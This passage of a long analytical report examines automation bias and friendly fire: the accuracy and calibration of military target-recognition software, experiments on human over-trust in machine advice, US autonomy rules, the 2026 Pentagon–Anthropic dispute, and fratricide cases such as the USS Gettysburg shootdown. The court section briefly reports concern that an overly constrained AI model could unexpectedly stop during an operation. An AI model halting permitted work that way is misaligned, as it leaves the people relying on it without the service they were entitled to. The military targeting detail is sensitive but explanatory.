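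The difference matters most when the software hides labels below a set confidence. Suppose it labels 1,000 vehicles and shows the crew only the labels with at least 80% confidence. In familiar conditions, it reports 95% confidence for 600 vehicles and 55% for the other 400, and these figures match the share of labels that are correct in each group. Snow then reduces its overall accuracy from 79% to 60%. The table compares two ways this could happen.

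| Conditions | Labels right, of all 1,000 | Labels shown to the crew | Wrong labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 79% | 600 | 30 |
| Snow, and confidence falls with accuracy | 60% | 150 | 7 or 8 |
| Snow, and confidence stays as high as before | 60% | 600 | 210 |

The software is equally inaccurate in both snowy cases. In one, it shows few labels, so the crew has to search by eye but can still trust the labels that appear. In the other, the screen looks the same as on a clear day, but more than a third of the labels are wrong.

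A recogniser's confidence, like predictive value, depends on the mix of targets, so it can also mislead when every vehicle looks the same as it did in training. If a recogniser is trained on equal numbers of friends and enemies, a 95% confidence in "enemy" that is accurate for that mix corresponds to only a 16% chance where friends outnumber enemies by 100 to one. A commander with a reasonable estimate of the mix could correct for this. Snow is harder to correct for because it changes the images themselves.

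### Measurements from the field

Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described one failure in a case reported by the news site Defense One in December 2021. An experimental target recogniser had worked on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence was about 90%.

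By Simpson's account, the software reported 90% confidence on the new images but was right about 25% of the time, a calibration error of about 65 percentage points. Some retellings instead describe a drop in accuracy from 90% to 25%. A user who believed the software's confidence figure would have expected one wrong label in ten and received seven or eight. Simpson blamed the training data, but he changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so his account can't show which change caused the errors. He also didn't say how many images were used.

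The best-known figures for Project Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps' human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software, which fell below 30% in snow. These figures are more useful than most because they compare software with people. But the rate of correctly identified tanks does not measure how often the software mistakes something else for a tank, which is the error that leads to friendly fire. The report also gave no figure for analysts in snow, so their lead over the software could be larger or smaller in those conditions than it is overall.

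Whether software that recognises 60% of tanks helps an analyst who recognises 84% depends on how they divide the work. Suppose there are 100 tanks, and the analyst and the software miss tanks independently. If the analyst searches everything and the software adds the tanks he missed, together they find about 94. If he checks only what the software marks, he confirms 84% of 60, or about 50, which is fewer than the 84 he would find alone. Having the analyst search everything gives up much of the time the software saves, however, and in practice he and the software would tend to miss the same tanks, such as those under trees.

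Speed is the stronger part of the case for Maven. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the corps used Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. It also cites press reports that US Central Command used the system extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, where information that once took hours or days reached commanders in minutes and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

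None of these figures measures accuracy in that war. The number of errors grows with the number of targets, so if 1% of 5,000 targets were misidentified, 50 strikes would go to the wrong place. There appears to be no public test result or audit from 2025 or 2026 that breaks down the accuracy of a fielded American recogniser by weather, range and type of target. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the software has become more accurate than the analysts since 2024, although image recognition in general has improved.

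### Random advice about whom to kill

If the software's errors are hard to measure, much depends on the person who reads its labels. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice from a robot. Participants saw eight greyscale pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right.

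| | 135 people, in a laboratory | 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

In the laboratory, whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. Online, people reversed 65% of their answers in response to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, slightly fewer than for a talking humanoid. In both experiments, people changed "enemy" answers more readily than "ally" answers, so accidental killings would be somewhat rarer than one would expect from the reversal rates.

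Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much. They had predicted that people would tend to defer to the robot, but they note that people might reasonably have disregarded a robot that called itself fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. However, the participants had little chance of telling a robot whose advice was random from a fairly good one. Someone who is right 72% of the time should expect to disagree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 37% of pictures, and they would still disagree on six or more pictures out of 12 about one time in four.

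Switching was also reasonable for anyone who believed the robot was good. If a person is right with probability *a* and believes the adviser is right with probability *x*, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree

odds that the adviser is right = (x ÷ (1 − x)) × ((1 − a) ÷ a)

For *a* = 72% and *x* = 80%, the odds are 1.56 to one in the robot's favour, a 61% chance that it is right. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Their mistake was holding this belief when their only evidence was that the experiment included a robot. A crew that receives a new aid without test results is in a similar position.

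Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model real targeting. Participants had to rely on memory, so they could not look again for a feature they had missed. An analyst can check the software's label against a picture still on the screen, so an experiment that allows checking is a fairer test of automation bias.

### Civilians, cadets and aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as extensively tested or still in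 testing. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts the first answer half the time, so if participants switched only when contradicted, they switched in about 46% of those cases, less often than with Holbrook's robot.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's AI knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated a 20% chance of switching to the AI's answer at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but it is weak evidence about misuse because it doesn't distinguish switches to right advice from switches to wrong advice. The top of the index also contains few people, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

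The participants also found the task very hard. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%), while guessing would give 50%. People this close to guessing lose almost no accuracy by taking advice from any source.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer by eye.

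| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who can do that need advice less. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed the full effect of skill. Timing may also have contributed, because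 the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen one make mistakes.

The rates for rejected advice may overstate disuse, which Kahn and colleagues consider widespread, because they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Five easier rounds for 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, should give about 524 advised rounds. The analysis includes 516, which is almost all of them. About 258 of these should have contained correct advice, and the researchers count 229 as rejections because the cadet did not switch. Cadets who identify most aircraft correctly would already have agreed with most of that advice. If the analysis does include those cases, the 44% is not a rate of disuse, and the true rate could be far lower.

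Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians switched about equally often under either description (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be if the description were honest, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Users who heed a statement of confidence benefit when it is true but suffer more than others when it is false. Simpson's recogniser, which was 90% confident but only 25% accurate, could therefore have misled the cadets more than the civilians.

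### Operators with military equipment

Experiments with trained operators and realistic equipment are rarer and smaller. Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, recruited 22 US Army drone operators for an hour-long mission in the Army's simulator. Their main task was to search a busy civilian area for a particular person while an imaginary target identification system alerted them to enemy armoured personnel carriers. They had to confirm or reject each alert before it disappeared. For half of the operators the system was 90% accurate, with 10% false alarms, and for the other half it was 70% accurate, with 30% false alarms.

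The researchers wanted the two versions to produce clearly different levels of trust, so that they could later study what else affects trust. Neither trust questionnaire showed a difference. Earlier research had led them to expect a gap of one standard deviation between the groups, but they found less than 0.2.

This does not show that operators ignore reliability. The pandemic had cut recruitment from a planned 34 people, and a study with 11 in each group would miss even the expected effect about 40% of the time. The two versions may also have been hard to tell apart, since they would differ by only two false alarms in every ten alerts. The groups did differ on two individual questions, and operators with the better system were more inclined to believe it over themselves when uncertain. But these were two questions among many, so chance could have produced one of the differences.

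Fatigue may also affect trust. The operators took part in the evening after working 12 hours or more, and the gap in trust between the two versions was largest among those who felt most tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people watch a system's accuracy more closely before they rely on it, contrary to the common expectation that they defer to the machine. With 22 people split across two systems and three levels of tiredness, each group had fewer than four members on average, so a much larger study is needed to test the finding.

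In 2020 the Army tested armed robotic vehicles in live firing at Fort Carson, Colorado, with soldiers controlling them from inside a modified armoured vehicle. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that four crews fired seven engagements each and reached the qualifying score in 23 of the 28. One inexperienced crew had four of the five failures because it was slow to identify and hit targets.

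The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the automated functions, despite substantial training. The vehicles' operators rated their trust in the cameras and other systems for seeing around the vehicle at 26 out of 100 on average, and the gunners rated theirs at 51. Both groups were reluctant to let the vehicle drive itself. The gunners rated its self-driving poorly although they had never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect the gunners had adopted the operators' opinion.

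The soldiers had reasons for not using much of the automation, so "disuse" may not be the right word. The displays had technical faults, and the vehicle's speed in autonomous mode was limited for safety. Brewer and colleagues give no accuracy figure for any target-recognition aid, so their results don't show whether a crew that searched for targets by hand was ignoring a good aid or avoiding a bad one. The good scores show only that crews could operate the vehicles well enough without relying on much of the automation.

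These trials and the robot experiment support opposite conclusions, and familiarity with the equipment probably explains part of the difference. Holbrook's participants never saw the robot make a mistake they could recognise, while the soldiers watched their displays fail. People seem to trust an unfamiliar machine readily and lose that trust quickly once they see it fail. If so, a confidently wrong label is dangerous because the operator won't notice the error unless he checks, and by then he may have fired.

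### What US rules require

The main US rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Kahn and colleagues still cited that version as national policy in May 2026. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. It allows such weapons but requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to activate the weapon, without approving each shot.

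Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts, to show that the weapon works as expected and keeps the chance of unintended engagements low. They must test again after a change to the system, including one that results from machine learning. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

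The directive exempts several categories of weapon from that senior review. One is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, which appears to cover the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. Another is weapons for which a person still selects the targets. A recogniser that marks vehicles on a screen for an analyst therefore needs testing but not senior approval, even if the analyst accepts nearly everything it marks.

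The directive sets no minimum accuracy. That is defensible, since an acceptable error rate depends on the mission and the mix of targets, but it leaves testers to decide what "realistic" means. Testing Simpson's recogniser only at its original angle would not have revealed its failure from overhead. The rule protects friendly forces only to the extent that testers anticipate where units will use the weapon.

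The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls on states to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a contract dispute brought the reliability of autonomous weapons before American courts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had supplied them to the Pentagon since March 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's court petition, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and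 on lethal autonomous warfare. Since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, "all lawful uses" could include them.

Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump accused it of endangering American lives for ideological reasons. Anthropic denied this and said that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons.

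The courts have split, largely because the laws differ. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The Washington majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions". The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and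 bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

The majority judges took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. In air defence, the equivalent is a missed enemy missile. Anthropic is concerned that a weapon could engage the wrong target. Both failures are possible in principle, and press accounts of the case do not give a rate for either. The figures for image recognisers in unfamiliar conditions are a reason for caution about removing humans from the decision, but they do not measure Claude, which is mainly a language model.

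The appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could reasonably treat a supplier's restrictions as a risk, but did not decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Seventeen former national security officials disagreed with the ruling in a brief of 20 October, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards.

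Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. According to the latest public filings and commentary, from late November 2026, the court had not ruled on the request, the California injunction remained in force, and the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the other law.

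## 2024–2026: Friendly aircraft shot down over the Red Sea and Kuwait

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both airmen aboard the downed jet ejected and survived. The cruiser was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that was attacking ships with missiles and drones. *Gettysburg* is an Aegis ship, and a month earlier Kahn and colleagues had presented the Navy's doctrine for Aegis as better protection against automation bias than the Army's doctrine for Patriot.

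US Central Command admitted at once that no enemy had fired on the jet, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy Super Hornet shot down over Red Sea*. The command's first statement did not mention the near miss. The Navy published its 152-page investigation, with many redactions, on 4 December 2025. Marine Corps Times quotes it at length, and Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, uses it in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* to reconstruct the night minute by minute. Shukla gives the wrong date for the report's release, but his times for the shots agree with Marine Corps Times to within about a minute.

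Military reports use UTC, which is three hours behind Yemen, so the shots at about 23.25 on 21 December came at about 2.25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen. Two other accounts give times that don't match the investigation's. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives "shortly before 2 a.m. local time", and Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* gives about 3 a.m.

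### The night of 21 December

The carrier had entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and *Gettysburg* joined it on the 18th. On the 21st the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi positions for the first time, and the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16.49 | Fighters take off to defend the ships |
| 17.11 | An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft takes off |
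| 18.15 | *Gettysburg* reports losing Link 16, a radio data network |
| 18.17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 18.21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 20.03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons, and the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| Just after 21.00 | Link 16 returns |
| 21.09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 23.23 | *Gettysburg* detects two incoming tracks |
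| 23.24–23.25 | *Gettysburg* announces an engagement by radio and fires an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile |
| About 40 seconds later | *Gettysburg* fires a second SM-2 at the other track |

The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The cruiser's crew had spent hours looking for objects flying towards the ships.

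The two jets had been refuelling other aircraft and were coming in to land. The first had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots, which is slow for a cruise missile. Its crew had switched off their electronic-warfare equipment, as they normally would for landing. They saw the SM-2 leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit.

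The second jet was five nautical miles behind, about a minute at that speed. Its crew saw the explosion and then a second launch, and the pilot accelerated to get away. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, about five seconds after its motor burned out. *Gettysburg* also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it. The ship's own helicopter was on its approach when the first missile launched. Nobody had warned its crew, and the flash flooded their night-vision goggles.

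### "Unknown", then a cruise missile

The jets first appeared as "unknown" on *Gettysburg*'s screens, and the team in the ship's combat information centre then identified them as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Several of the team's beliefs made this mistake easier.

They thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser's officers had not helped plan the strike, and the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. According to Shukla, the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which ships and fighters would hand targets over to each other. During the night, commanders also reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise his concern. If the crew had known that two tankers were still in the air, they would have had an obvious explanation for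 two aircraft descending towards the carrier.

The watch had also just changed. According to The Washington Times (2025), the sailors who took over did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators nevertheless found that they should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

*Gettysburg* had sailed with known problems in its IFF. Shukla reports that in the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode that replaced Mode 4. He calls these "casualties", but the Navy definition he quotes covers only serious faults that a crew cannot fix within 48 hours. Eleven of those a day is implausible, so the log probably also included shorter interruptions. In the last five hours before the shootdown, the IFF failed five times and the crew reset it each time. They did not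 report these failures to the strike group, although the group's standing orders required every American unit to have fully working IFF.

The consoles sometimes showed stale replies or no Mode 5 replies at all, and the system sometimes failed to match replies with the tracks it shared with other ships and aircraft. The new watch did not know about these faults, so their displays evidently gave no clear warning of them. A friendly aircraft whose reply the system had lost would have looked the same on the screen as an aircraft that had never replied.

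### What a missing reply is worth when the IFF may be down

Suppose that a working IFF gets an answer from 99% of friends and never from an enemy, and let q be the chance that the ship's IFF is down. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of an enemy by

1 ÷ (q + (1 − q) × 0.01)

The table applies this to a track that, on all the other evidence, has a 20% chance of being an enemy.

| Chance that the IFF is down | Odds of an enemy multiplied by | Chance of an enemy after no reply |
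|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 96% |
| 1% | 50 | 93% |
| 10% | 9 | 70% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

This silent track would look the same on the screen whether or not the IFF was working. An operator who is sure the IFF works should treat the track as almost certainly an enemy, while one who knows it is down should ignore the silence and still think the track is probably a friend.

The five failures in five hours allow a very rough estimate of q for *Gettysburg*. If each lasted six minutes before somebody reset the system, it was down for 30 of the 300 minutes, or 10% of the time. An operator who knew this record, but not whether the system was working at that moment, should have given a missing reply less than a tenth of its normal weight.

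He could also have checked the system against an aircraft he already knew to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter. If q is 10% and the known friend doesn't answer either, the chance that the IFF is down rises to 92%. If the known friend does answer, the IFF was working at that moment, although an intermittent fault may return seconds later. Software could run this check continuously and change the display when known friends stop answering. It would also need to track the age of each reply, because stale replies would make the check unreliable.

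Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in an article for Station HYPO that, as a further safeguard, the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and cannot fire at an aircraft that gives a valid answer. If so, the safeguard prevents fratricide only when the answer gets through, and it blocks no shots when the IFF fails. The Navy could reverse the design so that a ship with faulty IFF could not fire, but a ship whose IFF was down 10% of the time would then be defenceless during that time. A reasonable compromise would be to require a voice check with the carrier during a failure, although this would work only if the crew knew about the failure.

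### Seven safeguards

IFF was one of several ways in which the crew could have learned that the jets were friendly.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| IFF | Failed intermittently, and the new watch did not know |
| Link 16, over which aircraft report their own position and identity | Down for about three hours, then working again, but with a fault affecting those reports |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines the radar data of several ships and aircraft | Had known faults on *Gettysburg*, and IFF replies did not always match its tracks |
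| The ship's SPY-1 radar | The crew reduced its coverage while the helicopter was landing |
| The E-2D overhead | Had problems with its own radar |
| Knowledge of the flight plan | The crew thought that all the aircraft were back |
| Voice warnings | The crew did not hear or did not heed calls to cease fire |

The reduced radar coverage mattered because it interrupted the ship's view of the aircraft. A crew that has watched a jet take off, refuel others and turn for home has good reason to think it friendly even if its IFF reply disappears, but the crew has no such history for a track that first appears at close range. TWZ reports that coverage stayed low until shortly before the shots.

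If five safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But suppose that a ship spends 5% of her time in bad conditions, in which each safeguard fails half the time, and that each fails 7.9% of the time otherwise. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, so separate tests would give the same results as before. The chance that all five fail together is now

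0.05 × 0.5⁵ + 0.95 × 0.079⁵ ≈ 0.0016

or about once in 640 cases, more than 150 times as often.

*Gettysburg*'s safeguards shared several causes of failure. IFF and the shared radar tracks depended on software to match them. The cruiser's long absences from the carrier left her crew unfamiliar with the flight plan and with little practice communicating with the rest of the group. Combat strains all the equipment and every operator at the same time. The E-2D's radar trouble may have been a coincidence, however, and no one has published enough data to estimate how often such failures coincide.

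### Forty seconds to object

The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior countermands him. *Gettysburg*'s captain commanded the group's air defence, so he could fire without approval, and anyone who thought he was wrong had to intervene to stop him. This resembled Patriot's automatic mode, except that a person made the original decision.

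At 23.25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks", the symbols of friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had hit or missed well before then.

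The shots were about 40 seconds apart, so even an immediate order might have come too late for the second jet. A superior would have had to realise that the first target was friendly, suspect that the second was too, and make himself heard in a crowded combat information centre. Investigators still held that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the whole incident. That conclusion is more plausible for the period before the first launch, when the carrier's controllers were already talking to the jet. But the cruiser announced the track as her target about a minute after first detecting it, and the controllers would have had to recognise that track as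 the aircraft on approach to the carrier.

### The case against the captain

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. They wrote that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shot.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Eyer and The Washington Times indicate that this was an ordinary change of command after his tour, so his departure alone doesn't show that the Navy punished him. The Navy told reporters that it had held people accountable but refused to say whom or how. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited training.

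According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The crew as a whole can fairly be accused of misuse, since somebody had been resetting the IFF all evening. The criticism is less fair to the sailors who had just come on watch, because nobody had told them that the IFF was malfunctioning. The strike group did not know of the recent failures either. Reporting them would have taken almost no effort and could have changed how everyone interpreted the missing replies.

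The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when they think a decision is wrong) and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, yet it also describes faults in the cruiser's IFF and the E-2D's radar. The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, lists the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the decision to fire.

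The evidence of poor preparation is strong. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, and one official complained that the group never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else. The investigation also found that the cruiser was with the group on 23% of the group's flying days in the first three months, and that the two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart.

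### Repairs across the fleet

Navy officials told reporters that the problem in how Aegis worked with IFF affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting by December 2025. Since the shootdown, the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and had introduced 15 training measures, but officials said the software repairs were still under way.

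A software fault common to the fleet also makes the usual safeguard of checking with another ship less reliable, because both ships can lose the same reply. The Patriot batteries near Karbala similarly made the same mistake as each other in 2003. The E-2D or the carrier's approach controllers would be better sources because they could identify the aircraft without relying on the cruiser's software.

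The money and the training measures show effort, but they don't establish that the repair worked. Judging that would require the rate of IFF failures before and after the repair, and the time crews took to notice each failure. Even if failures became much rarer, crews could still misidentify friendly aircraft if the display gave no warning of a failure, because they would trust a missing reply more.

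Shukla reports that the Navy sharply reduced flying and tightened its air defence procedures after the shootdown. Such restrictions protect aircraft but can give an enemy an opportunity. Investigators learned that details had appeared on social media because the aircrew thought nobody was correcting the problem or taking responsibility for it.

### Eyer's account of the software

Eyer published his explanation before the Navy released its findings, relying on people he did not name. Later evidence supports parts of it.

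| Eyer's claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Aegis software held up IFF replies and position reports from Link 16 | Officials confirmed a fleet-wide software problem with IFF, and the investigation lists a fault in the position reports |
| The Cooperative Engagement Capability was down | Shukla lists it among the ship's known problems |
| Somebody on the carrier broadcast that the jet was friendly | The investigation describes unheeded calls to cease fire |
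| The jet was not transmitting on Link 16 | Doubtful, since Shukla writes that the aircraft had working links at launch |
| One of the cruiser's operators had received a valid Mode 5 reply before the helicopter landed | Unconfirmed |
| Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but his report stuck in the computer | Unconfirmed |

The last two claims are plausible but still conjecture. If true, they would make the case very similar to *Vincennes*, whose sensors had correct data that her captain did not get. Eyer argued more generally that the Navy might blame one captain and overlook faults in the software it had supplied to him. The evidence only partly supports this. The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, but the Navy also found the IFF fault in other ships and paid for repairs.

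### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the American war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. One of the pilots ejected again about a month later, after an Iranian surface-to-air missile hit the jet he was flying, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

US Central Command called the loss an apparent friendly-fire incident. In a statement that Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* reproduces in Romanian, the command said Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It gave the time as 11.03 p.m. on 1 March on the US east coast, or 7.03 a.m. in Kuwait, when it was already light.

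Three people familiar with the early findings then told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Kuwaiti forces, on high alert because of the drones, had declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar. Reuters could not verify this, according to zougla.gr's *Wall Street Journal*. Air & Space Forces Magazine also heard that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, as Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, but Central Command declined to comment. Both versions can be true, because a country's air defences include its fighters and the original statement did not specify the type of weapon.

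*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the F-15E losses appeared as friendly fire in September in data compiled by the Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress. The data support that classification but do not confirm who fired or show why the shooter thought the jets were hostile.

Because three F-15Es were shot down, a common cause is more likely than separate transponder failures, though the number of aircraft does not show which common cause it was. If each transponder had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a million flights. If the shooter's interrogator had a 1% chance of a fault, that would be 10,000 times as likely to leave all three without a reply. Wrong codes loaded into all three jets, or a ground controller's order to treat the whole formation as hostile, would also need only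 one mistake. The pilot who fired may also never have sent an IFF query.

### The claim about artificial intelligence

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links the loss to artificial intelligence. It asks whether all three jets failed to send an IFF reply, or whether the receiving crew or software failed to recognise one. These questions are sensible but are not evidence that AI was involved, since IFF can fail without machine learning, as it did on the Tornado in 2003.

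The reported details suggest instead that a human pilot fired three times at aircraft that Kuwaiti forces had declared hostile. Software may have influenced that declaration. To show that AI contributed, investigators would have to identify a program that labelled the F-15Es, establish that it used machine learning, and show that the label reached the people who made the decision. The United States used the Maven Smart System in the same war, but that is not evidence of how the Kuwaiti pilot identified the three aircraft.

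### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

The cause of the most recent loss is still uncertain. On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected off the coast of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, and an unmanned boat picked him up. Central Command said the next day, in a post quoted by enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, that the exact cause was under investigation.

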